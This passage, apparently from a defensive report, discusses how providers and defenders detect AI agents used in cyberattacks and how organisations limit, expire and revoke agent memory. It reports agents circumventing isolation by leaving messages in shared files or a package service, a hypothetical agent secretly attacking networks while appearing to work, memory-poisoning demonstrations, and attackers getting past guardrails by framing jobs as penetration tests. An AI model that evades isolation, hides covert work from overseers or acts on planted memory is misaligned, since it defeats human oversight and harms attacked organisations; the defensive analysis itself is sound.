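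The accounts may also belong to different companies' services, which is harder to fix. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that used a switching program to send work to Claude, Gemini or Codex. In a think-tank report on detecting offensive agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite an intrusion into the Mexican government and water utilities that combined OpenAI's models with Claude. They conclude that if this trend continues, no single observer will have enough data to detect such operations reliably. They propose an international exchange in which model providers, cloud companies and others would pool their signals.

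If an account is stolen, linking its sessions would mix the thief's work with the legitimate holder's. A sudden change in the account's behaviour might reveal the theft, but it didn't do so quickly at METR, where heavy use was normal. The market for stolen accounts is growing, and their average advertised price more than doubled in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

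Attackers who host the model themselves leave no records with a model provider. According to Infobae's *La IA automatiza el cibercrimen* (2026), Google found that some avoid commercial monitoring by running local models on servers they have broken into. The server's owner may be the only one able to notice, perhaps from the extra computing load. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that sophisticated attacks may eventually run from open models on private machines, beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud company.

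Even a provider that could see an attack may do little about it. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that criminals and spies had been using since at least August. ARTEX connects to whichever model the operator chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper models, partly because, as far as the FBI saw, those models applied no guardrails when the user presented the job as a penetration test. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so some of these attackers may have used its service and others a private copy. Better monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI would not detect either group.

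### The cost in privacy

A provider can link sessions only if it keeps some data from each one. In the example, a million accounts with 20 sessions each produce 20 million sessions, 200 of them from attackers. Keeping the full text of every session would mean storing 19,999,800 sessions from honest users, including their unpublished code, business plans and private questions.

It could keep only the text of flagged sessions, about 25,000, most of them flagged by accident or produced by testers. It would then avoid storing the text of more than 99.8% of sessions. But the check flags only a quarter of an attacker's sessions, so investigators examining the 10 attackers would lack the text of about 150 of the 200 sessions they needed. They would know that an account was suspicious but could not reconstruct what it had done or work out whom to warn.

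Providers could compromise by keeping brief summaries, though a summary can lose important details, just as an agent's own compaction can. Storing session text for security reasons also creates a target for intruders, because testers' sessions list weaknesses in their clients' systems, including some that the clients haven't yet fixed.

Sharing data between companies reduces privacy further. Two providers could exchange only payment card details or the addresses of attack servers, which reveal much less than a conversation, but a match would still connect one person's work at both companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose a system of verifiable identities for agents, and they recommend that governments and research funders invest in privacy-preserving technology for it.

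### The agent's memory store

A long operation should be easiest to recognise in the agent's own notes, because an overseer wouldn't have to piece it together from fragments. Some safety researchers have proposed that overseers monitor the external memory of advanced agents for signs of a major intrusion, such as a list of compromised machines' addresses. They had in mind a company whose own agent secretly attacks other networks while appearing to do its job.

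The proposal assumes that a serious attack takes a great deal of preparation, which the agent has to fit around its ordinary work. If reconnaissance takes 1,000 hours of effort and the agent saves its notes after every five, it saves and reloads them about 200 times. A monitor with only a 1% chance of recognising the operation at each save would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

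False alarms accumulate the same way. If each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless store, the monitor will flag 18% of harmless stores at least once over 200 saves. Both results assume the checks are independent. In practice, most of a note stays the same from one save to the next, so a monitor that misclassifies it once may do so every time.

The overseer must also be able to read the store, which is easy with text files, harder with entries that exist only as vectors, and impossible with OpenAI's encrypted compaction items.

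Even a readable note may not show whether the work is authorised, but an overseer who holds the contract can compare the targets in the notes with the systems the client agreed to include. For the agent that tests the hospital's 60 servers, an entry about a server that runs bedside monitors would be a clear reason to stop it, whatever the agent's intentions. Memory monitoring is therefore most promising for agents that a company runs itself. A provider that hosts customers' memory could also scan it, but usually wouldn't have the contract.

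Nobody appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for finding intrusions this way. The rates that have been published are for a different task, spotting entries planted by an outsider.

Intruders normally keep their notes on machines they control, so outsiders see them mainly when the intruders make a mistake. Help Net Security reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group found an exposed server running a system called "Recon", with a folder named "memory", another for OpenClaw, and files of agent instructions and knowledge. Soon afterwards the open folder became a working dashboard that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The names suggest that the agents had persistent memory, but they don't show what it contained or whether an agent reloaded it.

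Amazon's decoy model services are a more deliberate way to see such notes. They collected records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A decoy works even when the attacker hides the memory store well. However, it catches only attackers who use the decoy, and their agents' notes may be wrong. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* adds that Amazon couldn't verify successes the agents claimed on systems outside its view.

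The longest operations may come from what researchers call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, future systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous supervision. Many copies of such a system would have to share what they learned, so there would be far more memory to inspect than today. But the system could also set up its own computers and store that memory there, and the overseers who could interpret it might not have access.

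### The network under attack

An attacker can avoid the large model providers and hide the memory store, but still has to interact with the target's systems. The target's records of scans and logins don't depend on which model the agents use.

Attackers' current tools make these operations easier to detect than they might be. In November 2026, Google's analysts wrote that attackers' agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code, although the analysts expect that to change. The FBI similarly describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy. It advises defenders to look for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or privileges, and large transfers of data, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated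 Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

Defenders can use all of these signs without working out that an AI was involved. This helps because, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, almost nothing is known about such agents' signatures. Ordinary automated attacks repeat the same steps on every machine, so defenders who have studied one can recognise the rest. An agent can vary its method for each target, and it may resemble the legitimate agents that companies now run on their own networks.

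A long intrusion gives the defender many chances to detect it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which two models completed a simulated intrusion of 32 steps. If each step independently has a 2% chance of alerting the defender, an attacker gets through all 32 unnoticed with a probability of 0.98^32, or about 52%. At 5% per step, that probability falls to about 19%. This fits the think tank's argument that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success, as long as someone acts on the alert in time.

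The available measurements suggest that many break-ins go undiscovered for weeks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a worldwide median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, with and without agents, and include only those that were eventually discovered, so they aren't detection rates. They show that an AI agent used for espionage may have months to use its memory.

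The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The median dwell time is more than 100 times as long. A defender who notices such an intrusion after two weeks can assess the damage but not prevent it.

Each victim also sees only its own part of a campaign. In October 2026, attackers who had compromised application identities connected with ConnectWise's cloud backup service tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments. According to iAfrica, the security company Huntress identified at least 162 of these environments as compromised. A customer might see a few sign-ins by a familiar application, whereas Microsoft, which handles all of their sign-ins, could see the same application contacting thousands of customers in turn. Linking activity across victims has the same advantage as linking activity within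 the provider's records.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest several ways to give defenders who monitor networks more information. One is to build decoy systems that attract attacking agents, so that researchers can learn how they behave. Another is to give agents that deal with power grids, hospitals and similar services an identity that others can verify. An attacker's agent wouldn't carry an honest identity, so the scheme would help only once most legitimate agents had one and lacking one had become suspicious. An attacker could also defeat the scheme by stealing a legitimate agent's identity.

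### A campaign in under six hours

Linking sessions helps detect an operation only if the operation spans more than one session. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Google described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal credentials from others. According to Help Net Security, the attacker needed an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The attacker planned, built and ran the whole campaign in less than six hours, compromising thousands of credentials. The agents managed the scanning, fixed technical problems and changed network addresses without help.

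Such a campaign may need little lasting memory, because the agents didn't stop for nights or weekends and never had to wait for a person to approve the next step. They did use some saved state. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that prepared instruction files served as operational playbooks, a form of standing instruction. The agents must also have stored the stolen credentials somewhere. But the press accounts don't mention how many sessions the work took or whether any agent resumed from a record of its progress.

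In the invented example, an account that did all this in two sessions could never reach three flags. A monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions within a session would have a better chance of catching it, if the provider ran one and acted at once. Whether the provider can act that quickly depends on the false-alarm rate. Ten analysts who spend half an hour on each alarm would need about 50 hours to clear the 1,009 alarms in the first row of the table, and the campaign would be long over by then. They could clear the 19 alarms in the second row in about an hour.

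The networks under attack also had little evidence to work with. CyberInsider notes that the traffic came from the first victim's legitimate addresses, which would have made it harder to distinguish from normal activity. The first victim was probably best placed to notice the operation, since its own cloud systems had suddenly begun scanning unfamiliar networks.

Operations may become even shorter as they involve fewer people. In September, Google said it hadn't yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's November report includes a framework that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities without a person involved, which the researchers linked to attacks on French websites. GTG-1002 needed records partly because its agents had to wait for human decisions,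 whereas an agent that never waits can finish more of its work before its context window fills.

Spies who want to remain in a network for months will still need memory, and most of the methods above are suited to detecting them. CyberInsider considers prevention more important than detection against the fast campaigns, and its first recommendation is to tightly restrict what cloud credentials can do.

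## Limiting, expiring and revoking what an agent keeps

An organisation that runs its own agents can decide beforehand what they may keep, for how long and on whose authority. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the default. It is a perspective paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how well this works. Lin and colleagues, some of whom work for the memory company MemTensor, formally define several such limits. Every limit takes something useful away from the agent, but some take away much more than others.

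### Separate memory for each task

The simplest limit is to give each job its own store, so that the harness returns only entries that the job may use. Lin and colleagues write this rule as

*R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ scope(*m*)},

where *R* is the set of entries returned for a question *q*, *π* is whoever is asking, *M* is the whole memory, and scope(*m*) lists those who may see the entry *m*.

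A testing firm needs this rule if the same agent works for a hospital and a bank. With a pooled store, a question about database passwords could bring up the hospital's password during the bank's test. In MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users by Lin and colleagues, a pooled store returned one user's entries to another. The leak stopped when the researchers split the store, filtered entries by owner, or checked the owner of each search result.

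Separation also stops the agent from carrying lessons from one job to the next. If it learned in March that an installer hangs on the 30 oldest servers, it has to find that out again in April. The company could copy such lessons into a shared file after a review, but false entries can also spread between jobs through that file.

The rule has to cover other places where agents can leave information, as well as the official memory. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues review, researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool, and some passed the goals on through shared files. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in a similar way, by leaving messages in the package service.

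### Expiry dates

If a memory entry has an expiry date, the harness stops loading it after that date, which helps against both outdated and planted orders. Idan Habler, a Cisco researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, argues that companies wrongly assume an agent's memory is accurate because it is permanent. He wants them to govern memory as strictly as passwords, with expiry dates and explicit authorisation.

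A planted entry with a 5% chance of working in each session has about a 79% chance of working at least once over 30 sessions. Expiring it after seven sessions lowers that to about 30%, which is still too high for expiry to be the only defence.

An entry's expiry period should start when the information first enters memory. The planted text in *Zombie Agents* survived because the agent kept re-saving it, and a careless design would give each new copy a new expiry date. Lin and colleagues warn that a store that keeps whatever the agent used most often or most recently may also preserve hostile entries and discard legitimate ones.

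Giving every entry the same expiry period would be dangerous. Suppose the hospital's test lasts 14 days and notes expire after seven. If someone renews the list of targets but forgets the exclusions, then from day eight the agent has permission to test but no record of the servers it must avoid. Permissions should therefore expire by default, while prohibitions should last until a person withdraws them.

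An agent has to recheck facts that expire. If the status of each patched server expired weekly, the agent would use 200,000 tokens a week rechecking all 400 servers. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, suggests letting only unverified entries decay. That would take fewer tokens, but a false entry that had passed one poor check would stay in memory.

### Permission to write

The patching agent must record its progress but rarely needs to write its own standing instructions. The harness can let it add to the progress log while allowing only a named person to change the scope and the orders. Lin and colleagues would require the system to authenticate the source of every entry and check that the source is allowed to write it. This rule would have kept out the stranger's claim about a contractor, as long as the system treated the email's sender as the source rather than the agent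 that copied the claim. It would not have stopped the agent's mistaken entry "112: patched", because the agent was allowed to record progress.

Human approval takes the most time. If the agent proposes 60 entries a day and each takes two minutes to review, someone spends two hours a day on them. Kasneci and Kasneci warn of "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge. A person who approves 60 entries in five minutes provides little protection. Reviewing only changes to the scope and standing instructions is more realistic, because there may be only a few a week.

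Logs need a stricter rule than notes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an update-installing agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

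### Asking again on resumption

A saved permission shows only what the agent was allowed to do when it wrote the note. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. An agent that resumes from notes can rely on a decision that is weeks old. If a fault stops the hospital's 14-day test on day 13 and the test resumes on day 16, the notes still list it as authorised.

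To prevent this, the harness can check a current source, such as a register of contracts, before the agent acts on its notes. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and putting a time limit on any authority that one agent delegates to another. Without that limit, a forgotten subagent could keep working after the main job ended.

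The check has to restore access as well as remove it. Lin and colleagues propose testing this with a project assistant that has stored a confidential configuration in memory. A collaborator loses access to the configuration and later regains it. An assistant that relies on its memory could keep sharing the configuration after the first change, or keep refusing after the second because the earlier denial is still in memory.

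The main drawback is delay. The patching job has 24 handovers, so if a person had to approve each one and took 30 minutes on average, the job would spend 12 hours waiting. An automatic lookup in the register takes seconds, so the harness could do one every time and ask a person only when the scope has changed or the permission has run out. But if the register is offline, the agent must either stop, which leaves servers unpatched, or continue on a permission that may no longer be valid.

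### Deletion that reaches summaries and copies

Once an agent has summarised an entry, deleting the original leaves its content in the summary. A system can address this by recording the sources of every derived entry and using those links to find what else to delete. In LinEra, a cryptographic version of this approach described by Lin and colleagues, deleting a source makes the protected contents of its recorded descendants unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys.

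When the model writes a summary, LinEra counts everything the model could see at the time as a source for it. This is cautious, but it can destroy a lot of useful memory. Its developers tested it by deleting 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. The F1 scores below, out of 100, measure how well questions could be answered from the remaining memories before the system rebuilt any summaries.

| Text summarised at a time | Derived memories erased | Score before | Score after |
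|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

If a share *d* of the sources disappears at random, a summary of *k* sources loses at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

With *d* at 1% and *k* at four, this is 3.9%, almost exactly the measured figure. It would be about 90% for the patching agent's merged line "1–230: patched". An organisation that expects to delete entries should therefore have its agents summarise a few entries at a time, although the resulting summaries take up more of the context window.

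It is also hard to show that a deletion worked. Lin and colleagues count a deletion as successful if a set of test questions has less than a chosen probability of recovering the deleted content. Even if 300 independent tests recovered nothing, the true recovery rate could be about 1%, since at that rate there is a roughly 5% chance (0.99^300) of recovering nothing. The tests should also cover plans and working summaries in running sessions, because these can hold content that is no longer in the store.

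### Which documents are binding

The six agencies' guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), is advisory. It covers credentials, isolation and rollback, and lists memory among the things to monitor, but it has no advice on how long an agent should keep its notes or how to delete them. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out an agent that can change 400 servers.

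NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents, and NIST describes the results as guidelines. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten risks for agents. Like the NIST guidelines, the OWASP list is not mandatory.

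CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, from June 2026, is compulsory only for federal civilian agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. It covers patching, not what AI agents remember. None of these documents requires a private company to put an expiry date on an agent's notes, so a company that wants such a rule has to write its own.

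### Recovering a compromised agent

In this invented case, the patching agent has saved the false note about a contractor. Two weeks later, an administrator finds that one of the 40 servers never got its update, and that the contractor doesn't exist.

The administrator first stops the agent, its subagents and any scheduled runs, since a later run would load the same note. This requires someone with the authority to interrupt the job. CISA advises organisations to name such people in advance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

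The team then copies the memory, its version history, the session transcripts and the tool logs to a place the agent can't write to, doing so early because some harnesses delete old transcripts automatically. At the same time, a colleague revokes the agent's credentials, including any it passed to subagents. MeriTalk quotes research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, so revocation can't wait for a long copy to finish.

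Next, the team sorts the 500 entries in the copy by provenance.

| Origin of the entry | Number | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Installer output | 380 | Compares it with the servers' own logs |
| Colleagues' instructions | 60 | Asks the colleagues whether they still apply |
| Agent's summaries | 45 | Discards them and writes new ones from checked facts |
| Outside email | 15 | Keeps them only as evidence |

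The false note is among the 15, and three of the summaries repeat it. A search for the word "contractor" might have found those three, but it would have missed a summary that gave only the total of 360 servers.

The team builds the new record from the company's inventory and the servers themselves. It finds that 352 servers run the new version, 40 never received it, and eight have it installed but still need a restart. Server 112 is one of the eight. A search for hostile entries would have missed that error because nobody planted it.

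Finally, a manager approves a new work order with an end date, and the agent gets new credentials and a store that holds only the rebuilt record. The agent starts with five servers, and a person checks the results before it continues with the rest.

#### Why a clean image isn't enough

Reinstalling the agent's machine from a clean image, a saved copy of its original software, would be quicker but usually wouldn't erase the notes, because they are stored outside the image, in a separate folder or with the model's provider. If the team reconnects them, the new agent reads about the contractor in its first session and skips the same 40 servers.

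MemoryTrap, Cisco's demonstration against Claude Code, shows that this can happen in a real product. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), its effects lasted through reboots. Anthropic's fix removed the user's memories from the system prompt, the instructions a model trusts most. A false note can no longer gain authority that way, but a false fact can mislead an agent even without special authority.

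The team could instead restore a snapshot of the memory from before the email arrived. Lin and colleagues add a condition that is easy to overlook:

restored memory = *P*(memory at the time of the snapshot),

where *P* applies today's deletions and access rules. Without it, the snapshot would also bring back a password that the company has since withdrawn, or an instruction from someone who has left.

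#### Why erasing everything isn't safe either

Wiping the memory would delete both the false note and the evidence of where it came from. The team then couldn't tell whether the same sender had planted anything else or whether other agents had read the email.

The agent would also forget what it had finished. Installing an update twice is usually harmless, but restarting the 352 finished servers again, at five minutes each, would cause about 29 hours of downtime in total. An agent that pays invoices could pay them twice. One safeguard is a receipt for each completed action. In a design Lin and colleagues describe, the trusted software that carries out the action writes the receipt, so the agent can consult it without relying on its own notes.

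Wiping or restoring a memory doesn't undo anything the agent did outside it, such as sending a message or changing a firewall. Lin and colleagues also review a method that traces which actions depended on a faulty entry and repeats only those. With this method, recovery took less time and fewer resources, although some of the faults came back later.

### When the intruder runs the agent

All these measures depend on who controls the harness. Intruders who run their own agents set the expiry dates, grant the permissions and decide whether to delete anything. They may also adopt some of the same measures, as GTG-1002 did when it kept a separate record for each target.

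Defenders can't edit an intruder's notes, but they can change the systems the notes describe. Changing a password makes the saved one useless, closing a hidden account removes a route back in, and fixing a vulnerability stops the intruder from using it. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 on attackers' agent frameworks supports this approach. According to MeriTalk, the agency has responded to numerous incidents and finds that the frameworks increase speed and scale but don't change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, so ordinary repairs should still work.

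The company has to cut off the intruder's access before it changes passwords, or his agent may collect the new ones. ExecutiveGov reports a similar warning from CISA that a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. For the most dangerous flaws, the directive therefore requires agencies to check whether anyone had already broken in before the patch.

The changes also need to be nearly complete, because one working account may be enough for the agent to resume. The intruders in Taiwan had the passwords for 85 accounts. If a clean-up had a 99% chance of securing each account, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.99^85, or about 57%.

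Faster patching makes an intruder's notes obsolete sooner. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the directive's four risk factors: whether the software faces the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, down from an average federal deadline of two to three weeks. At one agency CISA studied, the three-day deadline applied to 1% of the flaws, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

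Even a three-day deadline does little against an attack as fast as some of the ARTEX intrusions, but it helps against an agent that returns weeks later to a saved list of weaknesses.

Some of the record will stay accurate whatever the defender does. The company can't take back stolen files, and it won't rename its staff or redesign its network after every intrusion. The agent can scan again and update its notes, so stale entries delay the intruder but may not end the operation. Stale entries can also expose the intruder. If the agent tries a retired password on an account that only software uses, the failed login is a strong sign that someone is working from an old record.

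Repairs at one company don't remove an agent's entries about other victims. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, an FBI programme that aims, among other things, to make intrusions easier to report. A prompt report could help investigators warn the other victims in time for them to change their passwords.
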